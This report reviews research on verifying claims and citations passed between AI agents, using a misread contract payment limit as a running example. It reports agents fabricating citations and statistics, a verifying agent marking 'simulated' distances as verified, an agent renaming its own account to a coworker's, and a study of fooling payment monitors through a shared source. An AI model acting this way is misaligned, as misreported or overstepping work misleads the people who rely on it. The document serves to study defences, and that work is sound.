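The system treats yellow claims differently depending on its mode. In Speed mode, it forwards them with a warning and doesn't count them as confirmed. In Strict mode, it looks for outside evidence on every yellow claim and has a language model decide. Balanced mode does this only for claims from agents with a central role, such as those that summarise or make the final decision.

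To avoid endless loops, the system limits how many times a sender can try again. Once the sender reaches that limit, the system removes claims that are still red, tags those that are still yellow as high-risk, and forwards them. This is the obvious point to bring in a person, especially if the next agent can spend money.

The green label can also spread errors. If the system confirmed the 84,000-euro limit by mistake, "56,000 euros remain" would follow from it and turn green too. The true figure of 48,000 would then turn red because it contradicts a confirmed claim. The system should therefore confirm claims only against the original document and have a way to withdraw a confirmation.

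The researchers planted one false claim per run in three widely used agent frameworks and checked whether it ended up in the final result. The table gives averages over all settings. Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes, and providers usually charge by the token. The costs are averages over runs that ended with a usable result free of the planted error.

| Method | Runs free of the planted error | Tokens | Seconds |
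|---|---|---|---|
| Agents review their own output | 32% | 12,749 | 91.8 |
| Speed mode | 89% | 21,227 | 149.7 |
| Balanced mode | 93% | 30,844 | 179.6 |
| Strict mode | 94% | 57,610 | 217.9 |

In a related test, runs without protection took 41.2 seconds and used 7,365 tokens, but only 2.2% of them stayed free of the error. The mode that uses the fewest tokens provides most of the benefit. Going from Balanced to Strict raised the average by one percentage point and used 87% more tokens.

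In the paper, each mode protected at least 89% of runs on average, but some settings fell below that. In LangGraph, Speed mode protected only 58.3% of runs when the false claim looked like a requirement of the task. When the claim looked like a security alert, all three modes protected 76.7%, so the extra checking in Strict mode made no difference there.

These disguises also limit how far the result applies to honest mistakes. When the researchers inserted a false claim plainly, most frameworks rejected it without the layer's help, so the layer added little. A misread contract limit is an intermediate case, because nobody has disguised it but the drafting agent has no reason to doubt it. Whether the layer would catch it depends on whether its evidence includes the contract. The researchers built their own knowledge base for the test, and a firm would have to supply one that covers its own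 documents.

The most useful result for a citation rule is that finding errors evidently helps little unless the software also stops them. This comes from tests with parts of the system switched off. When the system still checked claims but no longer held them back or returned them, only 3.1% of runs stayed free of the error, hardly more than with no protection, even though the checking used 34,991 tokens. When it no longer split text into claims, 40.0% of runs stayed free of the error, with very large variation between runs.

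A safeguard can also fail by stopping too much work. A competing safeguard that judged whole messages kept the planted error out of 79% of final results, but only 11% of its runs produced something both usable and free of the error, compared with 88% for Speed mode. A system that can return one wrong number for correction can keep the rest of the work.

### When the source cannot settle the matter

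Sometimes nobody can check a passage, for example because a web page has disappeared or an agent recorded a figure from a phone call. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) proposes judging such claims partly by who passed them on. The idea comes from classical Islamic scholars, who assessed sayings attributed to the Prophet Muhammad by the reliability of each person in the chain of transmission.

In Raja's design, each claim carries its complete chain of sources and agents, and each source and agent has a grade for a particular subject area. The claim's own grade is limited by the weakest grade in the chain. A gap in the chain lowers the claim's grade, and agreement between independent chains can raise it. The content is checked separately, since a reliable chain can still deliver a false claim. The system uses both results to decide whether to use the claim, send it for review or isolate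 it.

If two readings are each wrong 5% of the time and their errors are independent, both will be wrong only 0.25% of the time. Two readings of the same blurred scan are not independent, because the blur can cause errors in both.

Raja, an independent researcher, tested the design on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks. The system blocked every claim that had passed through a rejected source or agent, but this follows directly from the weakest-link rule. A more informative test was whether it could learn the grades from its own audits. It recovered three of four and missed the one with the highest fault rate, which had appeared too rarely in the audit data to be graded. Coverage, roughly the share of claims that the system cleared for use, never rose above 4.8%, so it would have held up nearly all of them.

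Grades can help a firm decide which claims to check first, but they are a poor substitute for checking the contract itself, because a reading agent that deserves a high grade for typed documents may still misread a scan.

### Typed records in place of prose

So far, the agents have written prose that software then has to parse. They could instead pass on typed records, in which each fact has a fixed place and form. For the payment limit, the fields might be the amount, currency, period and clause. If the finance system lists 48,000 euros and the agent enters 84,000, software can detect the conflict by comparing the two numbers. A required period field would also make it harder to mistake a yearly limit for a limit on each invoice.

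Bishop, Stull and colleagues (2026), in *Structured State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover*, tested a system of this kind, although not between AI agents. Thirteen students played a computer game in which they looked after five patients, and then wrote a report for whoever would take over. The game logged movements and deliveries but not conversations. The system turned both the report and the log into typed facts, such as which room a patient was in and what the patient needed. It marked each fact in the report as confirmed by the log, new or in conflict with the log, and kept both versions when they conflicted. It also removed outdated facts, such as a patient's need for medicine that had since arrived. A language model then wrote a new report from the result.

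The researchers estimated how much effort a successor would waste by acting on false statements in each report. With GPT-4.1-mini, the median was 45.67 units for reports written from typed facts and 180.0 for reports the same model wrote directly from the two accounts. The students' own reports had a median of 135.67, so direct summarising tended to increase the estimated waste. The two kinds of machine-written report did not differ significantly in how much useful information they contained. No successor actually took over the game, so these figures describe the reports and don't measure anyone's performance.

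The advantage disappeared with a stronger model, GPT-5.6-terra, whose reports written directly from the two accounts were at least as good as those written from typed facts. A firm that uses current models may therefore gain little accuracy from typed records alone. It would still gain a list of conflicts that a program or a person can inspect, whereas a model that summarises directly may resolve a conflict without mentioning it. The firm has to pass on the records themselves to get this benefit. The final reports in the experiment were prose again and did not show which statements the log had confirmed.

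Typed records can also lose information that has no field. On average, 35% of the clauses in the students' reports contained advice, warnings and other lessons from experience, and the system left most of this out. Bishop and colleagues suggest keeping such remarks in the writer's own words and marking them as unverified. In the payment case, a remark that the digits in clause 7.2 are hard to read would not fit the amount, currency, period or clause fields, but would be the best reason to check the contract again.

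## How often do citations supplied by AI systems support the claim?

A citation rule stops claims without a source, but an agent can satisfy it by citing a source that doesn't exist, covers something else or is out of date. The rule's value therefore depends on the quality of the agents' citations. Most measurements of citation quality come from search assistants and deep-research agents, which search the web in many steps and write long reports with references. Some of these products are chains of agents, but they cite public web pages rather than a firm's own files, so their error rates are only a rough guide to the payment case.

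### How a cited claim can still fail

A citation may point to something that doesn't exist. For example, the reading agent could cite clause 17.2 of a contract that ends at clause 12. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch, 2026) describes a New York lawyer who filed a brief in 2023 citing court cases that ChatGPT had invented.

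A cited source can also exist but not contain the claim. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan et al., 2026) traces such a case through AI-Q, Nvidia's open-source team of research agents. A note-taking agent described how to schedule computing capacity on Google's cloud, with commands, and cited a page of Google's documentation. The page exists, but the commands aren't on it. The agent writing the report then replaced the instructions with a vaguer sentence and kept the link, which made the invention harder to notice.

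In another AI-Q note, the cited source supported only part of the sentence. The source, a press release, confirmed that the accounting firm PwC had announced a billion-dollar investment in AI. The sentence also included the claim that this was roughly 0.5% of annual fee income, which came from other documents that the agent didn't cite.

Sometimes a source supports the claim but is itself wrong. If a page on the firm's internal website still gives last year's limit, an agent can quote it accurately and cause a wrong payment. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, treats a source's date and authority separately from whether the source exists and supports the claim.

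An agent may also write the claim before it looks for a source. A drafting agent that assumes a limit of 48,000 euros could search the folder for that number and cite the first document containing it, which might be an old invoice.

A citation can also point to another agent's summary instead of the original source. Hirsch and colleagues found this in MS-Agent, a second open-source research system, whose final reports sometimes cited an agent's note by its internal number. The reader cannot open the note, and an agent that can open it still hasn't seen the original source.

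### How many references exist?

Rao and colleagues tested links from ten systems made by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly models from 2024 and 2025. When a link didn't open, they searched for it in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. They counted the link as dead if the archive had a copy and as fabricated if it didn't. Depending on the system, 5.4% to 18.5% of links didn't open, and 3.0% to 13.3% were probably fabricated.

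This method can misclassify a real page as invented if the archive never copied it. The researchers still consider their rates conservative, partly because they didn't count pages that refused automated visitors.

Deep-research agents fabricated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for models that ran an ordinary search. This gap is due more to Google's agent than to deep research in general. Google's agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, supplied nearly three quarters of the deep-research links and fabricated 13.3% of those it supplied, while OpenAI's agent fabricated 3.5%.

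A larger test with newer models covered 168,021 links across 32 academic and professional fields. The share of links that didn't open was 4.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.5% for GPT-5.1 and 9.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

Fabricated links are the easiest citation failure to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a program that tests links and let them correct their answers. The share of links that didn't open fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The corrected rates may be slightly too low, because the paper's breakdown of GPT-5.1's final links lists 1.8% as probably fabricated. The program also couldn't classify 10% to 20% of links, often because of paywalls or blocks on automated visitors.

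A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran the same program but kept proposing links that had already failed, so the software at the handoff has to block them.

A citation check also has to distinguish a missing source from a temporary fault. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of agents on unsolved biomedical questions, the first count overstated fabrication more than tenfold because it treated refused requests as missing records. In the corrected count, almost every citation existed, but 15.9% of those led to a paper that didn't support the claim. The judge, a language model, read only titles and abstracts, so it may have missed support elsewhere in some papers.

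### How often does the source support the claim?

In *Cited but Not Verified*, Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models a web search tool and asked them for reports with citations. Software fetched each cited page, and a language model judged whether the page was about the same subject as the claim and whether it supported the stated facts.

For the eleven commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% of pages were on the right subject. But the share of claims that the pages supported ranged from 38.9% for GPT-5 Mini to 76.8% for Claude Opus 4.5, with GPT-5.4 at 47.7%. A reviewer who clicks on a link and sees a page on the right subject therefore learns little about whether the claim is true.

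Some of the failures may come from the scoring. It treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it, including any it was not meant to cover. An unsure judge also had to mark the claim as unsupported.

*DeepTRACE* (Narayanan Venkit, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) audited public search and research products in August 2025 with 303 questions. GPT-5 judged whether each source that a product listed supported each statement in its answer. Citation accuracy is the share of citations whose source supported the statement. The table also gives the share of relevant statements that none of the listed sources supported, whether or not the statement had a citation.

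| System | Citation accuracy | Statements without support |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 deep research | 79.1% | 12.5% |
| YouChat deep research | 72.3% | 74.6% |
| Copilot Think Deeper | 62.1% | 90.2% |
| Perplexity deep research | 58.0% | 97.5% |
| Gemini deep research | 50.3% | 53.6% |
| GPT-5 with ordinary search | 31.4% | 58.9% |

The paper's text gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3%, so one of the two figures must be wrong. Perplexity's row shows why citation accuracy isn't enough by itself. More than half of its citations were correct, but it supplied only about one for every five statements.

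Hirsch and colleagues measured citation recall, the share of claims needing a citation that are supported by the sources cited for them. Claims with no citation count as unsupported. Recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit, which runs on a much smaller model. TrajectoryKit often cited real sources for precise statistics it had invented.

In a larger sample of AI-Q's reports, recall was 64.5%, but 87.6% of the citations supported their claims. This difference is encouraging for a citation rule because software can easily block a claim that has no citation, though it is harder to catch the 12.4% of citations that don't support their claims.

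More searching may make citations worse. Onweller and colleagues varied the limit on how many tool calls, such as searches and page visits, two models could make. As the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 78.6% to 16.7% for GPT-5.4 and from 80.0% to 57.9% for Claude Opus 4.6. At every limit, more than 92% of links still worked and led to pages on the right subject. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of reading more pages from that of writing a longer report.

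Results from Hirsch and colleagues also suggest that combining sources is harder than summarising one. Mistakes appeared in 0.9% of sampled sentences when MS-Agent summarised a single page, and in 62.0% when AI-Q's search service combined several pages. The two systems used different models, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, an agent's report on one contract is probably more accurate than these web reports, but a report that combines contracts, invoices and emails may not be.

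Earlier figures are out of date. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, tested medical answers with SourceCheckup, a program they first presented in February 2024. They found that a working link didn't guarantee that the source fully supported the claim, even when the model could search. Developers have also replaced many of the models in the newer studies, so a firm should test its own agents before relying on any of these rates.

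### Correct and faithful citations

A citation is correct if the passage supports the claim. In *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*, Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) call a correct citation faithful only if the model received the document and the document influenced the claim. If a model learned in training that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and then cites a page because the page matches, the citation is correct but unfaithful. In their experiments, up to 57% of citations were unfaithful.

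For a single payment, correctness matters more than faithfulness. If clause 7.2 sets a limit of 48,000 euros, the firm can pay that sum however the agent arrived at it. Faithfulness matters when the firm is deciding whether to trust the agent with the next contract. An agent that assumes the usual limit and then finds a matching clause will look reliable until a contract sets an unusual limit.

A source can also influence an agent's output without supporting it, as with the misread clause 7.2. Wang and colleagues give the example of a false item in an agent's memory, which can cause an action but provides no support for it.

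Faizan and Alharthi (2026), in *ProvenAI*, try to record influence by removing documents. Their system gives a model ten documents and saves its answer and citations. It then takes away one document at a time, has the model answer again and calculates an influence score:

influence = 0.8 × change in the answer's words + 0.2 × change in the citations.

Each change is scored from 0, when the two versions are identical, to 1, when they have nothing in common. The cut-off for an influential document is the median score of the ten or a fixed minimum, whichever is higher. The system can then flag cited documents with little influence and influential documents that the model didn't cite. In the payment case, a developer would remove the contract and run the reading agent again. If the agent still reported 84,000 euros, the figure probably came from somewhere else.

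Faizan and Alharthi report influence scores for only one question, which asked whether the film-makers Scott Derrickson and Ed Wood had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited the right two documents. The system classed only one of those two as influential, along with seven documents the model had not cited.

This example is weaker than it looks. The average influence score was 0.97, so removing almost any document replaced nearly all of the answer's words. If that average covers all ten documents, the lowest score was at least about 0.65, because no score can exceed 1, so removing even the citation that the system classed as uninfluential changed much of the answer. The score does not distinguish new facts from new wording, so it is poor evidence of which document the model relied on.

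Removing one document at a time can also miss a document's influence. If the contract and a cover letter both state the limit, the agent may give the same answer when either one is removed, even if it used both.

The method also takes a lot of computation. Ten documents require eleven runs per question, so Faizan and Alharthi didn't measure influence in their main test of 7,405 questions. Instead, they compared the titles of the cited documents with the expected titles, which gave an average score of 71.55%. The answer was right in 53.53% of cases. A matching title doesn't show that any passage supports the answer. Their small model, with 3 billion parameters, may also cite differently from larger ones.

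### How reliable are automated support tests?

Almost all of the support rates above depend on a program's judgment. Some studies use an entailment model, which is trained on pairs of texts to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The newer studies mostly use a model judge, a general language model that receives the source, the claim and written grading instructions.

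Model judges agree with people fairly often, but far from always. In *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), the first version of the SourceCheckup study, GPT-4 agreed with doctors 88% of the time. Hirsch and colleagues compared their method with human labels on 50 sentences and found 76% agreement. Their task was harder than a yes-or-no question because it had six possible labels, and the human annotators sometimes disagreed with one another. For *DeepTRACE*, people repeated 100 support judgments, and their verdicts had a correlation of only 0.62 with GPT-5's, where 1 would be perfect. Onweller and colleagues adjusted their judge after reviewing 50 to 100 verdicts but give no agreement rate.

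A judge's errors also distort the measured support rate. Let s be the true share of supported claims, f the judge's false alarm rate and c its catch rate for unsupported claims. The measured rate will then be

s(1 − f) + (1 − s)(1 − c).

Suppose a judge is right 88% of the time about both supported and unsupported claims, so that f is 12% and c is 88%. If sources support 90% of a system's claims, the measured rate will be 80.4%. With the same judge, Claude Opus 4.5's measured 76.8% would correspond to a true rate of about 85%, and GPT-5.4's 47.7% to about 47%. Errors of this size could explain much of the shortfall for the best system, but not the results near 50%.

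If the same judge checked claims at a handoff, it would stop 88 of 100 unsupported claims but also 108 of 900 supported ones.

Some claims are especially difficult for these tests, although the agreement rates above don't show by how much:

- **Figures.** The grading instructions that Hirsch and colleagues adapted from earlier work allow "fully supported" if the source covers most of the information. A sentence with the right supplier, clause and year but the wrong amount could pass. The researchers also left tables out of their evaluation.
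- **Multi-step inference.** Their instructions don't require a citation for a conclusion drawn from earlier statements. "56,000 euros remain in the budget" might therefore never reach the support test, although it depends on the misread limit.
- **Several passages.** *DeepTRACE* and Onweller and colleagues compare a claim with one source at a time. If the contract gives the limit and a bank record gives the payments so far, neither document alone establishes how much the firm may still pay. Such a test would wrongly reject the claim. Hirsch and colleagues avoid this by letting the judge combine passages, but the judge then has to make the inference correctly.

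### Rules for better citations

Hirsch and colleagues tried two small changes to AI-Q. In one, they told the report-writing agent not to use information without a citation. In the other, they replaced the note-taking agents' summaries with excerpts from the cited pages. Each change raised citation recall from 64.5% to almost 70%, which left about 30% of claims without adequate support. The share of citations that supported their claims rose from 87.6% to 91.0% with the instruction and to 94.1% with the excerpts. The test covered only 50 questions, and the standard errors were 2 to 4 percentage points, so chance may account for part of the gains.

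Each of the following rules deals with a different failure and leaves others untouched.

| Rule | What it stops | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Open every source, and retry after a temporary fault | Invented references | The source is real but doesn't contain the claim |
| Accept only original documents | Citations that end at an agent's summary | The agent misreads the original, or the original is wrong |
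| Require an exact passage, which software copies from the source | Citations that match only the subject | The passage covers only part of the claim or omits an exception |
| Test each claim separately and compare every digit and unit | Partial support and wrong figures | The judge makes a mistake, or the claim needs several passages |
| Record every calculation and all its sources | Derived figures that nobody can trace | One of the starting figures is wrong |
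| Check the source's date and look for later versions | Outdated sources that the firm can identify | Nobody has filed the newer document |
| Remove the source and run the agent again | Some citations that the agent added afterwards | The agent used the source but misunderstood it |

A citation should include some of the text around the exact passage. Hirsch and colleagues found that 3.8% of AI-Q's excerpts and 6.4% of MS-Agent's had lost context needed to understand them correctly. If clause 7.2 sets a limit of 48,000 euros and the next sentence exempts emergency repairs, copying only the first sentence would block a valid repair payment. The software should therefore keep the whole clause and a link to the page it appears on.

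## Where in a chain of agents should a check stand?

Every check takes time and stops some correct work, so a firm that can't check everything has to choose where to check. In the payment chain, the misread limit is easiest to spot just after the reading agent, but a check just before the transfer can also catch the drafting and paying agents' mistakes.

Singh and Pawar argue for checking early, and even write that the timing of verification matters more than whether a system verifies at all. Their experiment is the most direct evidence on where to place a check, but it supports a weaker conclusion than theirs.

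### A wrong figure on its way through four agents

Singh and Pawar's chain of agents writes financial reports. A researcher takes exact figures from company filings, an analyst calculates changes and ratios, a writer turns the results into 300 to 500 words of prose, and a reviewer checks the text for internal consistency. Each later agent receives only the previous agent's text, so only the researcher sees the filings. Singh and Pawar used 140 of the 150 questions in FinanceBench, a set of questions with known answers about US company filings. A program altered two or three figures per question in the researcher's output, 346 in all, shifting amounts by 15% to 40% and percentages by 3 to 12 points.

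In an example of this process, the researcher agent gives Boeing's cost of goods sold as $71.2 billion, when the true figure is $63.1 billion. The analyst agent uses the wrong figure to calculate an increase of 8.3% on the previous year. The writer agent then reports "significant cost headwinds" and blames supply chain disruptions. The reviewer agent approves the report as well structured and soundly reasoned.

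The example's own numbers show how far the damage goes. A rise of 8.3% to $71.2 billion puts the previous year at about $65.7 billion, so the true figure would mean a fall of about 4%. The writer agent has explained a rise that, on these numbers, never happened. Anyone who corrects only the $71.2 billion leaves the percentage and the explanation in place. (The error is 12.8%, smaller than the program's minimum shift for amounts, so this is probably an illustration and not one of the 346 cases.)

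GPT-4o and a program then each searched every agent's text for the altered figures. GPT-4o acted as an auditor without any sources. The program compared the numbers with the known answers, the evidence from the filings and the researcher agent's text before the alteration.

| Text searched | Model judge, no sources | Program with reference values | Either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Researcher agent | 72.0% | 91.9% | 97.7% |
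| Analyst agent | 60.4% | 73.1% | 84.4% |
| Writer agent | 53.2% | 65.0% | 76.3% |
| Reviewer agent | 50.9% | 67.1% | 76.3% |

More than half of the judge's decline came at the first handoff, where agents turned plain figures into calculations. Singh and Pawar call the loss nearly irreversible because no one can look up a figure once an agent has worked it into a ratio or a phrase.

The program's results fit poorly with that. It still found 67.1% of the altered figures in the final text, slightly more than it found one step earlier. The paper's case-by-case breakdown also lists 13 figures that both instruments missed in the writer agent's text but at least one instrument found again in the reviewer agent's text.

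Some of the decline may be due to omission rather than concealment. In a later experiment with a different model, only 60.7% of the altered figures still appeared in the final report when the chain had no checks. A check can't find a figure that the agents have left out, but leaving it out does no harm unless something calculated from it remains.

### An end check that could not correct anything

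That later experiment ran the chain on Gemini 2.5 Flash in three versions: without checks, with one check after the last agent, and with a check at each of the three handoffs.

| Measure | No check | Check at the end | Checks at every handoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered figures still in the report | 60.7% | 58.4% | 16.2% |
| Reports free of altered figures | 18.6% | 20.0% | 68.6% |
| Quality score (1 to 5) | 4.16 | 4.44 | 3.93 |

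The difference in the first row is large, but position is only one of its possible causes. The checks at the handoffs marked a wrong figure and sent the next agent an instruction to use a corrected one. The end check used the same matching program, but no agent came after it, so it could only report an error. The design therefore varies both placement and the power to correct, although Singh and Pawar say that it isolates placement.

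This kind of end check doesn't change the report, so the gaps between the first two columns, 2.3 points in survival and 0.28 in quality, are best read as variation between runs. That variation also affects how large the quality loss from early checking looks, since 3.93 is 0.51 below the end check but only 0.23 below no check.

The experiment did not include an end check that can hold the report back or return it for correction. If such a check caught errors at close to the 67.1% rate that the matching program achieved on final texts, much of the advantage of checking early could disappear. The experiment also favours early checks because the program planted every error right after the first agent, so a later check had no new mistakes to find.

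In 87 of the 266 cases in which a check intervened, the altered figure disappeared but the next agent failed to put in the correct one. The quality score measured only internal consistency, so a coherent report built on a false figure could score higher than an accurate one with a figure missing. For a payment, a missing limit is much safer than a wrong one, provided the paying agent stops when the field is empty.

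These checks also had the unusual advantage of matching numbers against the right answers, and only one of their 266 interventions was on a correct value. A person checking against a contract has to find the relevant clause and read it, and these results don't measure how often people would then notice an error.

### Successive checks catch mostly the same errors

The check after the researcher agent flagged 75.4% of the altered figures, the one after the analyst agent 51.7%, and the one after the writer agent 10.7%. Singh and Pawar turn these into escape rates and multiply them to predict how many errors get past all three:

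0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 0.106, or 10.6%.

If so, the three checks together would have caught 89.4%, but they caught 76.9%. The check after the researcher agent flagged 261 figures and all three together flagged 266, so the two later checks added five.

The multiplication goes wrong because it assumes that a later check does as well on the errors an earlier one missed as on all the others. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, give the general form for two checks. If M₁ and M₂ are the events that each check misses an error, the chance that both miss it is

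P(M₁) × P(M₂ | M₁),

where the last factor is the second check's miss rate on errors that the first has already missed. In the financial chain, 85 figures got past the check after the researcher agent, and the two later checks, taken together, missed 80 of those, or 94.1%. The product is 0.246 × 0.941 = 23.1%, which is exactly the share that no check flagged.

The 89.3% escape rate at the last handoff is a share of all 346 figures, and most of those had already gone by then, as the next table shows. This weakens Singh and Pawar's reading that nearly nine in ten errors are beyond recovery once they are in prose.

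| Altered figures present in the text of the | No check | Checks at every handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Researcher agent | 96.8% | 96.8% |
| Analyst agent | 92.2% | 70.2% |
| Writer agent | 65.9% | 24.6% |
| Reviewer agent | 60.7% | 16.2% |

Only 24.6% of the figures were still in the writer agent's text. The last check flagged 10.7% of all the figures, so it probably caught more than two fifths of those that remained.

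The table also shows why overlapping checks can still be useful. Although the check after the researcher agent flagged 75.4% of the altered figures, 70.2% still appeared in the analyst agent's text. That share fell most at the next step, after a check that found almost nothing new. Some figures also dropped out at that step in the unchecked chain, but the fall was much steeper with the checks, apparently because the warning was repeated. Singh and Pawar conclude that the earliest check is worth more than the other two combined. That holds for finding errors but probably not for removing them, and they didn't test the earliest check alone. In the payment chain, it would be simpler to hold the message until the reading agent has corrected it, so that the correction doesn't depend on the next agent obeying a note.

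Checks overlap most when they rely on the same evidence. Wang and colleagues cite a study by Zanolini (2026) of AI monitors that approve payments, in which every reliable way of fooling the monitors relied on a source they shared. At the same level of safety, a rule that counted independent sources blocked 0.9% of correct payments, while the best rule that counted votes blocked 7.4%. So if a firm wants two checks on the payment limit, one could use the contract and the other could use the supplier's own copy or the signed purchase order.

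### What a reviewer without the sources can test

The reviewer agent in the Boeing example made no mistake of its own. It had only the text, and within the text everything agreed.

Reading the memo more carefully would not have helped. If the supplier's contract really had allowed 84,000 euros, the drafting agent would have written the same memo, word for word. A reviewer who sees only the memo therefore cannot tell whether the limit is right. They can check only whether the memo is consistent, which it would be in either case.

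Without sources, a checker can only judge whether a figure is plausible. Singh and Pawar asked several models to find the altered figures in the researcher agent's text under this condition, and the catch rates ranged from 51.4% for Llama 3 70B to 87.0% for Qwen3.5-397B. They break down the results for four of the models, which caught 71% to 98% of altered percentages but only 49% to 86% of altered dollar amounts. Adding several points to a percentage often makes it look absurd, but a cost that is 12.8% too high still looks plausible for Boeing, as does an ordinary sum like a payment of 84,000 euros in its own context.

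The last check therefore needs its own route to the evidence. In *When Messages Go Wrong*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied the value of such a route by dropping, delaying, cutting short or corrupting messages between agents. The study covers more than 29,000 runs, including undamaged ones for comparison. In two of the three arrangements, the evidence had only one route to the final decision, and 3.3% and 3.2% of the damaged runs succeeded. In the third, the worker agent's evidence also went straight to the deciding agent, and 53.0% of the damaged runs succeeded. Adding this route helped far more than replacing the model.

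Part of that gap comes from the scoring, which counted some tasks as failures when the answer was right but the expected evidence hadn't arrived. The faults also came from damage in transit, which is different from an agent misreading a page.

For the payment case, the exceptions are more useful than the headline result. When the evidence was damaged before it reached the worker agent, the extra route changed the success rate by less than one percentage point, because both routes carried the same loss. Forwarding a second copy of corrupted evidence repeated the corruption, while fetching the evidence again from the source could repair it. An extract from the reading agent would likewise repeat the 84,000, so the reviewer has to see the contract itself.

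### Where errors enter in runs that fail

The planted errors can't show where agents go wrong on their own. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs from six multi-agent systems, mostly on question-answering tasks. Claude, a language model, read each run in full, traced the failure to the earliest fault that led to it, and judged which controls could have reached that fault.

The median fault in the question-answering runs came early, 18% of the way through, and the failure typically became visible another 67% of the run later. Of the 95 faults, 34 arose while an agent was carrying out a step and 24 while it was planning. Another 13 arose during task setup, and in most of those a manager agent had passed its team a garbled or substituted version of the task. In 42% of the faults, an agent had adequate information but made the wrong decision. In 26% it invented facts, and in 11% it misread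 or dropped an observation, as in the payment case. Misread or dropped observations tended to take longer to surface than invented facts, with a median of 8.5 steps against 5, though there were only ten of them.

In 68 runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, but agents acted on it in only 7. In 19 runs, an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One verifying agent noted that the distances it was checking were "simulated" and still reported the gyms as verified. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The response was usually a new plan based on the same false belief.

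The next table lists the controls that would have reached the most runs. Several controls could count for the same run.

| Control | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| Independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored | 74% |
| Task terms and limits fixed at the start | 67% |
| Checking a belief against the outside world before acting on it | 43% |
| Rule for stopping a run that is getting nowhere | 40% |
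| Recording the source of each stored fact | 38% |
| Human review | 33% |

When the model had to name the single most direct control, it chose recorded sources most often, in 20 runs, and never chose human review. It chose recorded sources mostly because a rule against storing claims without a source would have blocked invented claims.

The precise shares make these judgments look stronger than they are. No one reran the agents with a control in place, and no human annotator repeated the work. People had separately marked the decisive mistake in 88 of the runs. The model chose the same step in 40 of them, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. Looking for the earliest fault favours early answers, and early errors that agents repaired don't appear in a sample of failures. The runs contained no human reviewers, and in 92 of the 95 no action touched a shared or outside system. The study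 therefore supports checking early and reading the evidence, but it gives almost no basis for judging a check placed just before money leaves the firm.

### Placing checks in the payment chain

The following example uses assumed numbers to compare positions for a check. In 1,000 payments, the reading agent misreads 50 limits, and the later agents make 30 other errors, such as a wrong account number, always in different payments. A check against the contract catches 90% of the misreadings if it comes right after the reading agent, and 70% if it comes when the memo is finished. That drop is a little smaller than the one the matching program showed between the first and last texts in the financial chain. A check of the memo alone catches none of the misreadings. Any check before the transfer catches 80% of the later errors.

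| Checks | Misreadings stopped | Later errors stopped | Wrong payments left |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 80 |
| Before the transfer, memo only | 0 | 24 | 56 |
| After the reading agent, with the contract | 45 | 0 | 35 |
| Before the transfer, with the contract | 35 | 24 | 21 |
| After the reading agent with the contract, and before the transfer with the memo only | 45 | 24 | 11 |

Including the contract in the late check prevents 35 wrong payments without adding a check. If the firm can have only one check, this late check is the better choice unless the later agents are very reliable. The early check stops ten more misreadings, but the late check stops 80% of the later agents' errors, so the early check stops more errors overall only if the later agents make 12 or fewer. The financial chain was designed to have no later errors, which helps explain why Singh and Pawar recommend spending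 on the first handoff.

If a chain has two checks, one should come right after an agent takes a fact from its source. In the payment chain this is the handoff from the reading agent, where the check should compare the amount, the currency and the period with clause 7.2. No agent has yet calculated anything from the limit, so a correction changes only one number. The instruction to the agents also needs checking against its source, because so many failures began with a garbled task. The software can send every agent the firm's original request alongside the previous agent's version of it.

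The other check belongs immediately before an act that nobody can undo, because any error that enters after the last check goes straight into the payment. It should examine the transfer itself, not the last agent's message. In 25 of 58 failed runs that Wang and colleagues examined, a content filter had cut off the coordinating agent, and the surrounding program then issued a final answer that no agent had written, so a check on the last agent's output would have missed it. The check should also include asking the bank whether the payment has already gone through. In UndoBench, a 2026 test that Wang and colleagues cite, simply retrying after a lost confirmation duplicated the action in 53% of trials.

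An agent can do something in the middle of a run that restarting it won't undo. Wang and colleagues describe an agent in a simulated company that had to ask a coworker named Alex Turner where to find some code. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else and spent the remaining 81 turns waiting for a reply. Restarting the agent from an earlier point would not have restored the account name. A check at the end of the chain would have come too late, but a check on changes to user accounts would have stopped the renaming.

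Between these two points, the handoff from the drafting agent to the paying agent brings in no new fact from a source and moves no money. A program can test the arithmetic there, and a person would add little. Singh and Pawar would also place checks where several agents' results merge and before an agent writes to shared memory. They tested neither placement, but both follow from the same reasoning, since one wrong entry in memory can reach every agent that later reads it.

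Checking at every step also stops more correct work. Three checks that each stop 5% of correct payments will together stop 14.3% of them if their false alarms are independent. Elina (2026), in *Maat*, reports a worse case from tests of her company's own product, which compares messages between agents with fixed rules taken from contracts and policies. In a simulated insurance chain, a check between the decision and the payment stopped a payout of 1,310 euros where 810 was correct. But when Elina reviewed all 94 stops across six kinds of work, 35 were false alarms. Counting those as failed work, the checked chains did worse than the unchecked ones in four of the six. Most of the false alarms occurred because the checker carried over failures from earlier runs, switched to its strictest setting and then overlooked sources that the agents had supplied.

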